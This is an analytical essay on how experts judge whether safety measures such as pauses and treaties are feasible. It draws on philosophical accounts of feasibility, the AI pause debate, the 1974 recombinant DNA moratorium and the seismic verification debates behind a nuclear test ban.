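# Claims that a safety measure is infeasible: how experts reach them and whether they hold up

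## What a claim of infeasibility says and how experts arrive at it

Safety measures for a dangerous technology are often restrictions. Scientists may agree on a moratorium, a temporary halt to a defined activity, and governments may sign a treaty or limit how fast the work goes. Some critics argue that a restriction would do more harm than good. Others argue that nobody could carry it out, and if they are right, there is little point in weighing its benefits. A feasibility claim is a statement that people can or cannot adopt a named measure, make it work, or keep it in force. Experts have made such claims about genetic engineering, nuclear testing, biological weapons and AI.

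In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", while arguing that developers should slow down. His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely. The last two reasons bear on whether a pause is desirable. The first bears on feasibility only if we also assume that those states would continue while others stopped. A slowdown also needs competitors to hold back, so if only a pause is infeasible, it must face an obstacle that a slowdown does not.

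### Five grounds for the same word

The Internet Governance Project, a research group that works on internet policy, makes a fuller argument in its June post *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026). It contends that a moratorium would need every government and every computer firm to comply, and that some do not want to. The big powers, it argues, would not trust each other enough to stop or to open their hardware and software to foreign inspectors, and each would have a strong incentive to defect. Even if violations could be reliably detected, nobody could enforce the agreement against a large state. A pause that worked would also mean worldwide surveillance of computing.

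That is several claims in one paragraph, and evidence against one of them leaves the rest standing. Sorted by ground, claims of infeasibility come in roughly five kinds:

| Ground | What the speaker asserts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing tools | Nobody has the means to carry out the measure, or could build them in time | A working method, or a credible date for one |
| Undetectable cheating | A party could break the agreement without the others noticing | Trials in which inspectors find planted violations |
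| Refusal | A party whose consent the measure needs will not give it | That party's consent, or its consent to something similar |
| Breakdown | The parties would sign and later defect | Similar agreements that lasted |
| Excessive cost | The measure would work, at too high a price | A lower estimate of the price, or a higher estimate of the harm without it |

A measure is technically infeasible if the tools to carry it out or to detect cheating don't exist and couldn't be developed in time. It is politically infeasible if the people whose consent it needs would refuse it, or would agree to it but not keep to it.

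Given this distinction, some people who seem to disagree about an AI pause are mostly talking about different obstacles. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to build the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development (an "Off Switch") in case the political will to do so ever arises. The Internet Governance Project grants that research on verification (checking from outside whether the parties keep an agreement) might help, but holds that getting rival states to commit is the hard part. Both could be right, though the two kinds of obstacle also interact, since a government that refuses to sign because it fears cheating may change its mind once inspectors can detect it.

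Cost differs from the other reasons for calling a measure infeasible. In *The feasibility issue* (2018), a survey of the philosophical literature, Southwood argues that judging an option "too costly" is different from judging it "infeasible". People stop considering an option they think is infeasible, but they should keep considering a very costly one, because every alternative may turn out to cost more. An expert who calls a pause infeasible, meaning that it would cost too much, has ruled it out without comparing its cost with that of the alternatives.

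### The philosophical accounts

Philosophers came to the concept of feasibility through the old principle that "ought" implies "can". Brennan and Southwood (2007), in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, asked what "can" means here, and defined feasibility as a reasonable probability of success, conditional upon trying. This standard is stricter than bare possibility. No law of logic or nature stops a person without medical training from performing a delicate brain operation successfully, but the operation is not feasible for them because they would probably fail if they tried. Feasibility also differs from likelihood. A lazy father may be almost certain to stay in bed with the newspaper on Saturday instead of watching his daughter's hockey game, but going is feasible because nothing would stop him if he tried.

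Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility* (2012), distinguish a yes-or-no sense of the word from a graded one. Hamlin (2017), in *Feasibility Four Ways*, sets out the two tests. On the yes-or-no test, an outcome is feasible for an agent only if the action that would bring it about conflicts with no hard constraint, meaning one that nobody can breach in any circumstances. The graded test uses soft constraints, which apply to some degree and vary from place to place. Outcome A is more feasible for one agent than outcome B is for another when, given those soft constraints,

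P(A | the first agent tries) > P(B | the second agent tries).

Neither a pause on AI development nor an arms treaty would break a law of physics. Physics may limit what an instrument can detect, but mistrust, lobbying and expense are soft constraints, which make success less likely but not impossible. Someone who calls such a measure infeasible therefore nearly always means that its chance of success is low, and could say how low. The judgment also needs a date. Hamlin distinguishes what is feasible absolutely from what is feasible relative to the knowledge of a period. His example is space flight, which was infeasible given the knowledge of the early twentieth century but feasible by the end of it.

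Defining feasibility in terms of trying causes problems when agents cannot bring themselves to try. Southwood describes a case in which the champion swimmer Michael Phelps has a pathological fear of jellyfish, and a stranger is drowning among harmless ones. Phelps would save the stranger if he tried, but his fear makes him incapable of trying. Brennan and Southwood's definition counts the rescue as feasible, which seems wrong to many philosophers. Zofia Stemplowska responds in *The incentives account of feasibility* (2020) by calling an action feasible if some conceivable incentive would make the agent likely to perform it successfully, even if nobody is in a position to offer that incentive.

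This matters for treaties because experts disagree about whether a reluctant government is more like the lazy father or the frightened swimmer. When an expert says that Washington or Beijing "cannot" accept a limit, that claim is too strong under Stemplowska's test if a trade concession, a security guarantee or a bad accident would change the government's position.

Southwood points out that even if every member of a group can do its part in a joint project, it remains an open question whether the members can work together in the way the project requires. For example, six governments might each be able to halt their own laboratories but be unable to coordinate a joint halt.

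### Success if tried, and the chance that it happens

Someone who wants to predict the future needs more than the chance of success given an attempt. Carey (2025), in *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility*, argues that people put feasibility judgments to several uses, among them deciding what to deliberate about, assigning blame, drawing comparisons with precedents, and predicting. For blame, it is enough to know whether the lazy father would have got to the game had he tried. For prediction, one must also know how likely he is to try. If a measure cannot come about without a serious attempt, then

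P(it happens) = P(serious attempt) × P(success | serious attempt).

Suppose an expert thinks there is a 5% chance of a serious attempt at a pause, and a 60% chance that such an attempt would succeed. The chance that the pause happens is then 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03, or 3%. A measure's conditional feasibility is the chance that it succeeds if the relevant actors seriously try it, which here is 60%. This expert can truthfully tell a minister that a pause is very unlikely but would probably succeed if seriously tried.

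Suppose a colleague reverses the figures, giving a 60% chance of an attempt and a 5% chance that it succeeds. The forecast is still 3%, but the practical advice is different. On the first expert's numbers, a campaign that raised the chance of an attempt to 50% would raise the chance of a pause to 30%, whereas on the colleague's numbers even a guaranteed attempt would raise it only to 5%. If both report only that a pause is infeasible, the minister cannot tell which situation she is in, and any scoring rule (a formula for grading forecasts against events) would grade both 3% forecasts the same.

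The 60% also depends on who is assumed to be trying. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the United States makes a serious attempt, and a 25% chance that China joins if it does. If both countries try, the chance of success is still 60%. If the United States tries without knowing whether China will join, its chance of success is 15% (0.25 × 0.60). The chance of a joint attempt happening at all is 5% (0.20 × 0.25), so the chance that one happens and succeeds is 3% (0.05 × 0.60). People could honestly answer "is a pause feasible?" with any of these three figures, and those who give different answers may still agree about the facts. Carey gives a domestic example, in which campaigners against the death penalty may find that voters respond to its expense and ignore appeals to human dignity. The voters could vote out of respect for dignity, but the campaigners cannot make them do so and have to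 plan accordingly.

### How experts form the judgment

Few experts write down numbers like these. More often they think of something similar that was tried before, judge what the rival wants, and guess what everyone else would accept. They also have their own interests.

The use of past cases has been studied most closely in climate policy. In *The feasibility of climate action*, Jewell and Cherp (2023) borrow a contrast from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleague Dan Lovallo. Someone taking the "inside view" treats the case as unique, studies the plan and its obstacles, and imagines how events might unfold. Someone taking the "outside view" ignores most of those details and looks at how a class of similar cases turned out. Kahneman and Lovallo thought the outside view much more likely to be realistic when people apply both with equal skill. Jewell and Cherp warn that a more elaborate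 account of the barriers can make people more confident in a storyline without making it more accurate. They have in mind hopeful scenarios of falling emissions, but a vivid story of how a treaty collapses may well have the same effect.

Their remedy begins with the outside view and brings the details back at the end. The analyst defines the target, picks past cases, measures their outcomes on a common scale, maps them by the features that seem to have mattered, and places the target among them. One of their examples is an Australian plan to replace coal power with wind and solar. The planned fall in coal use is about as fast as Britain's past decline in coal power and France's in oil power, but these precedents support the plan less than their speeds suggest. Britain's decline stalled for a period, and its later part happened while electricity demand was shrinking. France mostly switched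 to nuclear power. The Australian plan involves neither falling demand nor nuclear power.

The conclusion depends almost entirely on which past cases the analyst picks, and Jewell and Cherp concede that no fail-safe procedure exists for picking them. Few cases match closely, and loose matches are easy to dismiss as irrelevant. Their earlier paper, *On the political feasibility of climate change mitigation pathways* (2020), reports that one group of scholars pointed to the rapid building of nuclear plants in France and Sweden and concluded that other countries could do the same. Another group pointed to the low recent rate of building worldwide and ruled nuclear power out. Neither group asked where, when and for whom the past cases had been feasible.

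Energy researchers have plenty of data. One study that Jewell and Cherp describe drew on the growth of wind and solar power in 60 countries. But anyone judging whether a technology can be halted has only a handful of treaties and moratoria, each unlike the others, and can reach a pessimistic or an optimistic conclusion depending on which ones they choose. The Internet Governance Project relies on one relevant case, its own failed effort to promote a neutral international body for attributing cyberattacks, to which rival states would not commit.

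Reading a rival's intentions is harder still, because the remedy depends on what the rival wants. Imagine two governments that can each race or hold back. If both like joint restraint best, each needs only confidence in the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would most like to race while the other holds back, but prefers joint restraint to a joint race, so an agreement needs inspection and penalties. In a deadlock, at least one government prefers a joint race to joint restraint, and inspection won't help unless something changes what that government wants or what it gets in return. An expert who mistakes a prisoner's dilemma for a deadlock will call an achievable treaty infeasible. The evidence is also poor, because governments publicly say what they would never accept as a way of bargaining.

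Researchers can sometimes measure what voters and firms would accept instead of guessing. Jewell and Cherp cite Jesse Jenkins's estimate of the highest carbon price that American businesses and consumers would tolerate, which was about one-hundredth of the price that would reflect the damage carbon does. Jenkins concluded that the economically ideal price was politically out of reach and that other policies were needed as well. Most judgments about moratoria have no such estimate behind them, and people are often wrong about what others accept. Opposition can also change. Germany had a large coal industry and strong reasons to resist a phase-out, but Jewell and Cherp's earlier article recounts how the government negotiated one with the affected parties and committed more than €40 billion in compensation. A government with more money or stronger institutions may be able to bear a cost that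 would stop another.

Experts' own interests can also influence their judgments of feasibility. Jewell and Cherp observe that researchers who develop climate scenarios with policy makers gain recognition and funding from doing so, and may avoid hard questions about feasibility because the answer could be that their partners' target is out of reach. This puts pressure on them to call things feasible. The head of an AI company has a reason to call a pause infeasible, since it would interrupt the firm's main business, and an organisation founded to campaign for a pause has its own reasons for optimism. Such interests are a good reason to ask what a judgment is based on, though they do not make it false.

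### Four verdicts and a biased sample

Once time has passed, one can ask what became of a feasibility claim. For a claim that a measure is infeasible, there are four possible verdicts:

- **Overturned:** people achieved the measure.
- **Borne out:** people seriously tried the measure and failed.
- **Mixed:** parts of the measure, or of the claim, went each way.
- **Untested:** nobody seriously tried.

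A serious attempt means that people with the power to carry out the measure put negotiators, money or law behind it. An open letter is not enough. The "untested" verdict prevents the common mistake of treating the absence of a treaty as proof that it was impossible. "Overturned" also needs care, because a measure can succeed without showing that the expert was wrong. Measures given a 3% chance should succeed about three times in a hundred, and an expert who called a treaty infeasible "this decade" may have been right even if governments signed it thirty years later.

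Famous cases are a poor guide to how often experts are wrong to call a measure infeasible, because historians write more often about measures that succeeded. Suppose, for illustration, that experts call 100 measures infeasible, governments seriously try 20 of them, and 8 succeed. Historians write about 6 of the successes, since an "impossible" treaty makes a good story, and about 3 of the 12 failures. Someone who reads all nine histories finds the experts wrong 67% of the time, but the experts were wrong about only 40% of the measures that governments tried. Nobody knows how the other 80 would have gone. They would probably have succeeded less often, because governments tend to try what already looks promising, although some may have gone untried only because an expert had called them infeasible.

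## The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA experiments

In July 1974, eleven American biologists asked colleagues worldwide to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA. People have since cited the pause as a precedent for halting risky work on viruses and, more recently, on AI.

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different sources, often different species. Biologists cut DNA with enzymes, some of which leave "sticky" ends that attach to any other piece cut the same way. They can join a toad gene to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry and copy. Once inside a bacterium, the plasmid is copied along with the toad gene. By 1974 researchers had done this with toad DNA, and several groups were planning to use DNA from viruses and other animals.

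The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium. Some of its strains live in the human gut and swap genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. Fredrickson, who directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of this research, from 1975 to 1981, recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) how the alarm began. In 1971 Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg to object to a plan to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Berg postponed the experiment. Two years later, after hearing how easily the new enzymes could splice DNA, scientists at a conference in New Hampshire asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg. He convened a small group in April 1974, where Norton Zinder reportedly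 said that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments.

### What the letter asked for

In the group's letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published in *Science* on 26 July, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists to defer two types of experiment. Type 1 was constructing new plasmids that might give bacteria an antibiotic resistance or toxin-making ability they lacked, or that would combine resistances to several medically useful antibiotics in a way not found in nature. Type 2 was joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. The signers feared that bacteria might spread such DNA among people, making cancer or other diseases more common.

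The signers asked researchers only to weigh carefully any experiments joining ordinary animal DNA to plasmids, not to stop them. The deferral of other experiments was to last until someone had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to prevent spread. The signers also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that the risk was potential rather than demonstrated, and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

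### Who said it could not be done

There were reasons to expect the pause to fail. The method was simple enough that people talked of high-school students using it within a few years, and some argued that nobody can hold back a technique once the idea for it exists. In the nearest precedent, NIH had begun asking outside scientists who wanted samples of certain hybrid viruses to sign a promise to take precautions, and Fredrickson reports that a number of them broke that promise.

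Even establishing what the halt covered was hard. *Nature* printed the letter with a word missing, and Ephraim Anderson, who studied gut bacteria for Britain's Public Health Laboratory Service, concluded that it banned his long-standing research. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, endorsed the letter's aims but not necessarily its scope, and proposed restricting more categories of work. Berg replied that two of those categories would cover virtually every experiment he could think of.

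Yet Fredrickson records no prominent critic who flatly predicted that scientists, at home or abroad, would ignore the request. Most of the objections he describes concerned whether the halt was wise or what would follow it.

In *DNA Biohazards*, a memorandum to the NIH director that August, the Nobel-winning Stanford geneticist Joshua Lederberg (1974) called the main thrust of Berg's committee "entirely commendable". He objected to the suggestion that self-restraint was new to science, because it implied that scientists had been irresponsible until then and needed policing. He feared that careless arrangements for enforcement and compliance would produce a "smothering blanket" of rules. He thought international restraint was possible, and pointed to the precautions against carrying microbes between planets, which governments had written into fairly formal agreements.

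James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, had signed the letter, but by February 1975 he wanted the halt to end. Another biologist, Maxine Singer, immediately asked him what had changed in six months. According to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015), he and Lederberg also warned that regulating risks nobody could quantify might bring police into the laboratory. That comes closer to a feasibility claim, since it implies that nobody could regulate such risks in a tolerable way. Watson later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response", as quoted in Distillations magazine, but that criticism does not imply that the halt was infeasible, and everyone had obeyed it.

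### Seven months of deferral

As far as anyone knows, everyone obeyed the pause. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls it "universally observed". Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission, says more cautiously that no violations of the voluntary phase are known. The cautious wording is better because there were no inspectors to check for violations.

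There is also some direct evidence of restraint. Curtiss wrote to the signers and hundreds of other biologists that he would stop his Type 1 experiments and would not start any of Type 2. In France, the government's research agency imposed a similar moratorium through its grant reviews that summer, so compliance there was not purely voluntary.

The promised international meeting opened on 24 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg chose the participants, about 90 from the United States and 60 from twelve other countries, including five from the Soviet Union. On the second day a working group proposed an elaborate scheme of safeguards. Lederberg said he worried about its "crystallizing into legislation". Anderson asked which members of the group had handled organisms that cause epidemics, and almost none had.

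Two things helped the meeting to agree. Sydney Brenner of Cambridge promoted "biological containment", the use of bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Then, on the third evening, a panel of lawyers described how the scientists might be sued for negligence or face action by government agencies if they failed to regulate themselves. Fredrickson thinks the lawyers made the scientists more determined to finish their task. The next morning the participants overwhelmingly backed Brenner's proposal that work should proceed with safeguards and that "the pause is over". Four or five people, among them Lederberg, Watson and Stanley Cohen, voted against the statement as a whole. Cohen, a pioneer of the technique, protested that he could not support a text whose wording he had not seen. Anderson voted for it and later explained that he had not had time to consider all the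 issues.

In place of the halt, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels of containment, to be matched to the estimated risk:

| Level | Main precautions | Examples of experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
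| Low | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not ordinarily exchange genes |
| Moderate | Gloves, lower air pressure inside the room, weakened bacteria and plasmids | Putting DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals into bacteria |
| High | Airlocks, showers, treated air and waste, rigorously tested weakened organisms | Adding antibiotic resistance to the more virulent human pathogens |

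Scientists were still not to clone DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or DNA containing toxin genes, or to grow more than ten litres of a culture that could make harmful products. The summary statement acknowledged that early estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive", and said that scientists would revise the levels as they learned more.

### The NIH guidelines and the breaches

Within a day of the vote, a new NIH committee adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The full guidelines followed in July 1976. They ranked laboratories from P1, which needed only standard practice, to P4, which needed airlocks and protective clothing. They also ranked host bacteria from EK1, the ordinary laboratory strain of *E. coli*, to EK3. Only about one in 100 million EK2 bacteria could be expected to survive outside the laboratory, and for EK3, researchers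 had to confirm that such bacteria were safe by feeding them to animals.

Members of Congress introduced sixteen bills on recombinant DNA over several years, but none passed. NIH could enforce its guidelines without a statute because it funded the vast majority of the research and could withhold grants. When an environmental group discovered that Charles Thomas of Harvard, who thought the dangers "imaginary", had no agreement on file at NIH, his recombinant DNA grants went on hold for five months. Investigators found that he had followed the safety rules throughout. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy, deliberately violating the guidelines and the rules on human subjects. He resigned as head of his department and lost several grants, even though he had done the work abroad.

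The breach at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) took longer to become public. In January 1977 the NIH committee provisionally approved a plasmid called pBR322, but nobody could use it until the NIH director certified it. Axel Ullrich, a German researcher new to the country, heard about the approval by telephone, apparently mistook it for certification, and began using the plasmid to clone the rat gene for insulin. A colleague, Peter Seeburg, used the same plasmid to clone the gene for rat growth hormone. According to Cook-Deegan's chronology, Ullrich learned on 4 February that the plasmid was uncertified, confirmed on 2 March that the cloning had worked, and destroyed the bacteria on 19 March, after the head of his laboratory had consulted NIH's deputy director. He then repeated the work with a plasmid that was certified but less safe.

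The laboratory's directors announced the cloned gene at a press conference in May without mentioning the breach. The public learned of it on 30 September from a reporter at *Science*. Cook-Deegan calls the violation initially inadvertent, but a federal judge in a later patent case doubted how thoroughly UCSF and NIH had investigated it. This breach of written rules stayed out of the news for six months after a senior NIH official heard of it, so a small breach of the pause in 1974 could have never been noticed.

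### Why it held

The halt held partly because the scientists best placed to break it had signed the letter calling for it. Cohen and Herbert Boyer of UCSF had developed the new technique together. According to an account that Fredrickson cites, Cohen worried that the committee would single out his field and threatened to publish his own letter. Berg then invited him to sign. The field was also small, and its leading members knew one another from the same workshops. Researchers competed to publish first, so a secret experiment would have been of little use to whoever did it. This check was imperfect, because the UCSF team could repeat its work by permitted means and publish the repeated version.

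The main funders overlapped as well. NIH supported laboratories in Europe, including some at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, and few biologists could risk offending it. But NIH had not yet threatened anyone's grant during the voluntary phase, so fear of losing funding probably explains biologists' obedience after 1976 better than their restraint in 1974.

Scientists also gave up little by pausing. The letter covered two types of experiment, a meeting was promised within months, and scientists who waited had reason to think their rivals were waiting too. Some of the delay outlasted the formal halt. In February 1976, *The Genetic Engineers Still Await Guidlines* (Powledge, 1976) described the research as having been in limbo since July 1974.

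Finally, little money was at stake at first. According to the Asilomar statement, the technique had no practical application yet. But Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, shows that commercial interest began during the halt. Stanford filed for a patent on the basic methods in November 1974, and in 1976 Boyer helped to found the company Genentech. The UCSF breach took place during a race to clone insulin. One breach is weak evidence that restraint fails once there is money to be made, and the rules had also changed. In 1974 biologists only had to refrain from certain experiments, but by 1977 they had to know the difference between an approved plasmid and a certified one.

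Scientists also had reason to pause for their own safety. If a recombinant bacterium was dangerous, the people handling it would probably be the first to fall ill, and Berg had dropped his SV40 experiment partly because he could not be sure that his staff were safe. Restraint is easier in that situation than in an arms race, where each side hopes to gain from what it builds. All these conditions were present at once, so we cannot tell from this case which of them a halt requires.

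### The public and weapons

Critics complained at the time that the scientists were regulating themselves. Time's *DOOMSDAY* quotes the gibe that "the incendiaries formed their own fire brigade". An open letter to the conference from Science for the People, a group that included molecular biologists, called for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The participants never formally discussed the letter. The historian Sheldon Krimsky later argued that the organisers should have invited specialists in infectious disease and groups concerned with the environment and workers' health, though he conceded that the organisers might then have lost control of the issues. A broader meeting might have earned more public trust but would have struggled to reach agreement in three and a half days.

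The Asilomar statement dealt with accidents and did not mention weapons. In April 1976 the Federation of American Scientists warned that someone could put genes from disease-causing organisms into hosts that spread rapidly, and that the 1972 treaty against biological weapons would need enforcing. A voluntary pause among university biologists could do little to stop a government from doing such work in secret.

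Historians returned to these omissions at the fiftieth anniversary in 2025. Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, an essay on the meeting's "dark side", recalls that the participants were terrified of accidentally creating diseases. Yi writes that the meeting ostensibly centred on hazards while commercial interests were gaining influence, and quotes a participant who later complained that it did "little or nothing" about the effect of big business on universities and society. Stanford had defended its patent partly as a way to control how people used the technique, but Yi finds little evidence of effective control in the cloning races that followed. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, compare the meeting with the biological weapons treaty, which came into effect a month later, and note that individual scientists organised the meeting while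 nation states organised the treaty.

### Verdicts

The 1974 pause **overturned** the claim that nobody can hold back a technique once it exists, though only for a narrow class of experiments and a short time. Nobody tried to stop the whole field, so a long or total halt remains **untested**. The pause also **overturned** doubts about whether a voluntary halt would hold across borders, but this verdict is less certain because nobody was checking compliance.

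The verdict is **mixed** on whether the experiments could be clearly defined. Scientists understood the two types of experiment well enough to defer them, but in the final hour at Asilomar they were still arguing over how to classify hazards.

Lederberg's fear that regulation would smother research also gets a **mixed** verdict. Congress passed no law, but several local governments imposed moratoria, and NIH did not substantially relax its rules until the end of 1978. By then many biologists, including Curtiss, thought the usual laboratory strain was harmless. The warning that nobody could regulate unquantified risks without police was **overturned**, because committees and funders regulated such risks using rough estimates. Watson's call to end the pause gets no verdict because he never claimed that pausing was infeasible.

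## Nuclear test bans and on-site inspection in the Soviet Union

Governments that considered giving up nuclear tests in the 1950s wanted proof that their rivals had done the same. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had all tested hydrogen bombs by the end of 1957, and fallout was spreading around the world. A ban could end the fallout and slow the development of new weapons, because designers could not be sure that a new type of bomb worked without exploding one.

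Opponents of a test ban argued that it was technically infeasible because the Soviet Union could move its tests underground, where nobody outside the country would detect them. They also argued that it was politically infeasible because, if detection required inspectors on Soviet soil, Moscow would never let them in. In 1981 many arms control experts were just as sure that Moscow would refuse President Reagan's "zero option", an offer to abolish a whole class of missiles.

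### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

Tests in the open air were easier to detect than underground ones. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002), the United States detected the first Soviet test, in August 1949, through routine air sampling over the Pacific. An underground test leaves most of its debris in the rock, so monitors depend mainly on seismometers, which record ground shaking.

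Detecting a tremor is easier than identifying its cause as a bomb. About 7,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more occur each year, and about 60,000 of magnitude 3 or more. The smaller the bomb, the more earthquakes it must be distinguished from.

Seismologists can tell explosions from earthquakes by the waves they produce. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction. This produces strong P-waves, which reach a seismometer first and move rock back and forth along the line of travel. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other. This produces stronger S-waves, which move rock from side to side, and stronger surface waves, which resemble ripples on a pond. A shallow earthquake's surface waves are typically six to eight times larger than those from an explosion with equally strong P-waves. The first motion from an explosion is a push at every station, whereas an earthquake pushes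 towards some stations and pulls away from others. Seismologists can also rule out an explosion if the source is very deep, such as 50 kilometres down, because nobody buries bombs at that depth.

Surface waves from small explosions are too weak to measure from far away. For these explosions, seismologists need stations within about 1,600 kilometres, where they can compare high-frequency P-waves and S-waves. These stations detect much smaller events, but the waves reach them through the Earth's uneven crust, so analysts have to study each region before they can interpret its signals.

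To estimate an explosion's yield (its energy, expressed as a weight of TNT), they use a formula:

magnitude = A + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The constant A depends on the local rock. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a later review from the same Academies, puts A at 4.45 for eastern Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union conducted most of its underground tests, and at 4.05 for Nevada, where P-waves travel less efficiently. A one-kiloton test in Kazakhstan therefore shakes distant seismometers about 2.5 times as hard as the same test in Nevada. American scientists drew their early conclusions from Nevada, so they had reason to think Soviet tests were harder to detect than they actually were.

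### Rainier

On 19 September 1957, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American weapons programme, exploded a 1.7-kiloton device 900 feet beneath a Nevada mesa. This test, called Rainier, was the first that stayed entirely underground. The commission had announced it in advance so that seismic stations could try to record it, according to the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Rainier event*.

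Harold Stassen, who had just resigned as President Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, wanted a two-year halt to testing and thought eleven or twelve monitoring stations inside the Soviet Union would be enough to detect violations. On 28 February 1958 he told a Senate subcommittee that every seismic instrument within 1,000 miles had recorded Rainier. A week later the AEC issued a report that put the maximum distance at about 250 miles.

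The journalist I. F. Stone remembered newspaper items about stations in Toronto and Rome that had detected the test. According to the Reno News & Review (2019), he drove to the Coast and Geodetic Survey, where seismologists gave him details of 19 stations that had recorded it, including one in Arkansas, 1,240 miles away. On 10 March the AEC corrected its figure to 2,320 miles, the distance to Fairbanks, Alaska, and more than nine times its original figure.

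AEC commissioner Willard Libby called the error "inadvertent", but the Federation of American Scientists' *Cessation of Nuclear Tests* (1958) reports that AEC officials had told a congressional committee about the Alaskan recording in a closed session in January. Others saw a deliberate campaign. Bendiner (1958), in *AEC false reports were used to derail ban on bomb tests*, linked the AEC's report to the physicist Edward Teller, a leading opponent of a ban, who had just said on television that disarmament was "a lost cause". According to Stone, Teller argued that the Soviets could test underground, in space or behind the moon without anyone ever knowing.

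The correction removed the evidence for the strongest version of the technical claim, but it did not show that a ban could be policed. Libby pointed out that it was still unclear whether distant stations that had not been alerted could detect such a tremor and identify it as a nuclear explosion. This objection was fair, because Rainier's observers had known when and where to look. The Reno News & Review blames the false figure for a six-year delay in reaching a treaty. That seems too strong, because the AEC withdrew the figure within four days, and by July scientists from both sides were in Geneva working out how to monitor a ban.

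### The experts at Geneva

The conference lasted from 1 July to 21 August 1958. Herbert Scoville, a CIA scientist, describes it in detail in an article for intelligence officers (Scoville, in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*). The Western delegates insisted on discussing only technical questions, but nearly every answer had political consequences, because it determined how many foreigners would have to work inside the Soviet Union.

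The need to identify underground tests determined the size of the network. To recognise an earthquake by its first motion, the experts wanted at least five stations to receive a strong signal. The Western side calculated that identifying one-kiloton tests worldwide would take about 650 stations, while the Soviet side proposed 100. The West then suggested designing for five kilotons instead. Western experts calculated that this would take 160 to 170 land stations, and Soviet experts calculated 130. The Soviets accepted the Western figure, which meant 15 to 20 stations on their territory, each with 30 or more staff.

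Even this network would leave between 20 and 100 events a year, each at least as strong as a five-kiloton explosion, that could be either earthquakes or bombs. Inspectors would have to visit the sites. The search would be hard because the debris from a deep test stays in a small volume of rock, and they might have to look for fresh tunnels and finally drill hundreds of feet for a sample.

The Soviet delegates agreed to inspection in principle and accepted that aircraft carrying foreign observers might sometimes collect air samples over their country. Before the conference, many of the American delegates had suspected that Moscow wanted a weak system so that it could test in secret. Scoville reports that every Western representative he discussed this with had changed his mind. The Soviets had pressed for a system sensitive enough to catch one-kiloton tests, which a government planning to cheat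 would be unlikely to want.

In the autumn the three nuclear powers stopped testing and began negotiating a test-ban treaty. The experts had based their plan on a single underground test, Rainier, and new data soon weakened the plan. American scientists had exploded several more devices underground in October 1958, and Time later reported that the results showed small tests to be far harder to detect than Washington had supposed. The Americans came to regret offering a 180-station network, while the Soviets embraced the offer and for months refused to hear the new evidence. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, James Fisk, who had led the Western experts, thought the new data much more reliable than Rainier's but warned that further tests could change the estimates again.

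### The big hole

In 1959 Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the American military, raised the more serious problem that a large test could pass for a tiny one if the bomb went off in a large enough cavity. A bomb packed tightly in rock crushes and cracks its surroundings, which sends out strong waves. In a large cavity, the gas spreads out before it reaches the walls, and the pressure may be low enough for the rock to spring back unbroken. Latter calculated that this might make the signal about 300 times weaker. Seismologists call this effect decoupling, and American negotiators presented it to the Soviets at Geneva.

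James Killian, Eisenhower's former science adviser, wrote to his successor about what they came to call the "Latter Hole" (Killian, in *Memorandum From Killian to Kistiakowsky*). He proposed giving the Soviets the whole theory and agreeing with them on experiments, including nuclear ones, to test it. If the muffling proved as strong as Latter thought, negotiators might have to drop underground tests from the ban, but if it proved much weaker, they would have a firm basis for designing a monitoring network. Killian hoped for results within two years and was "not convinced that this additional complexity invalidates the concept of monitoring".

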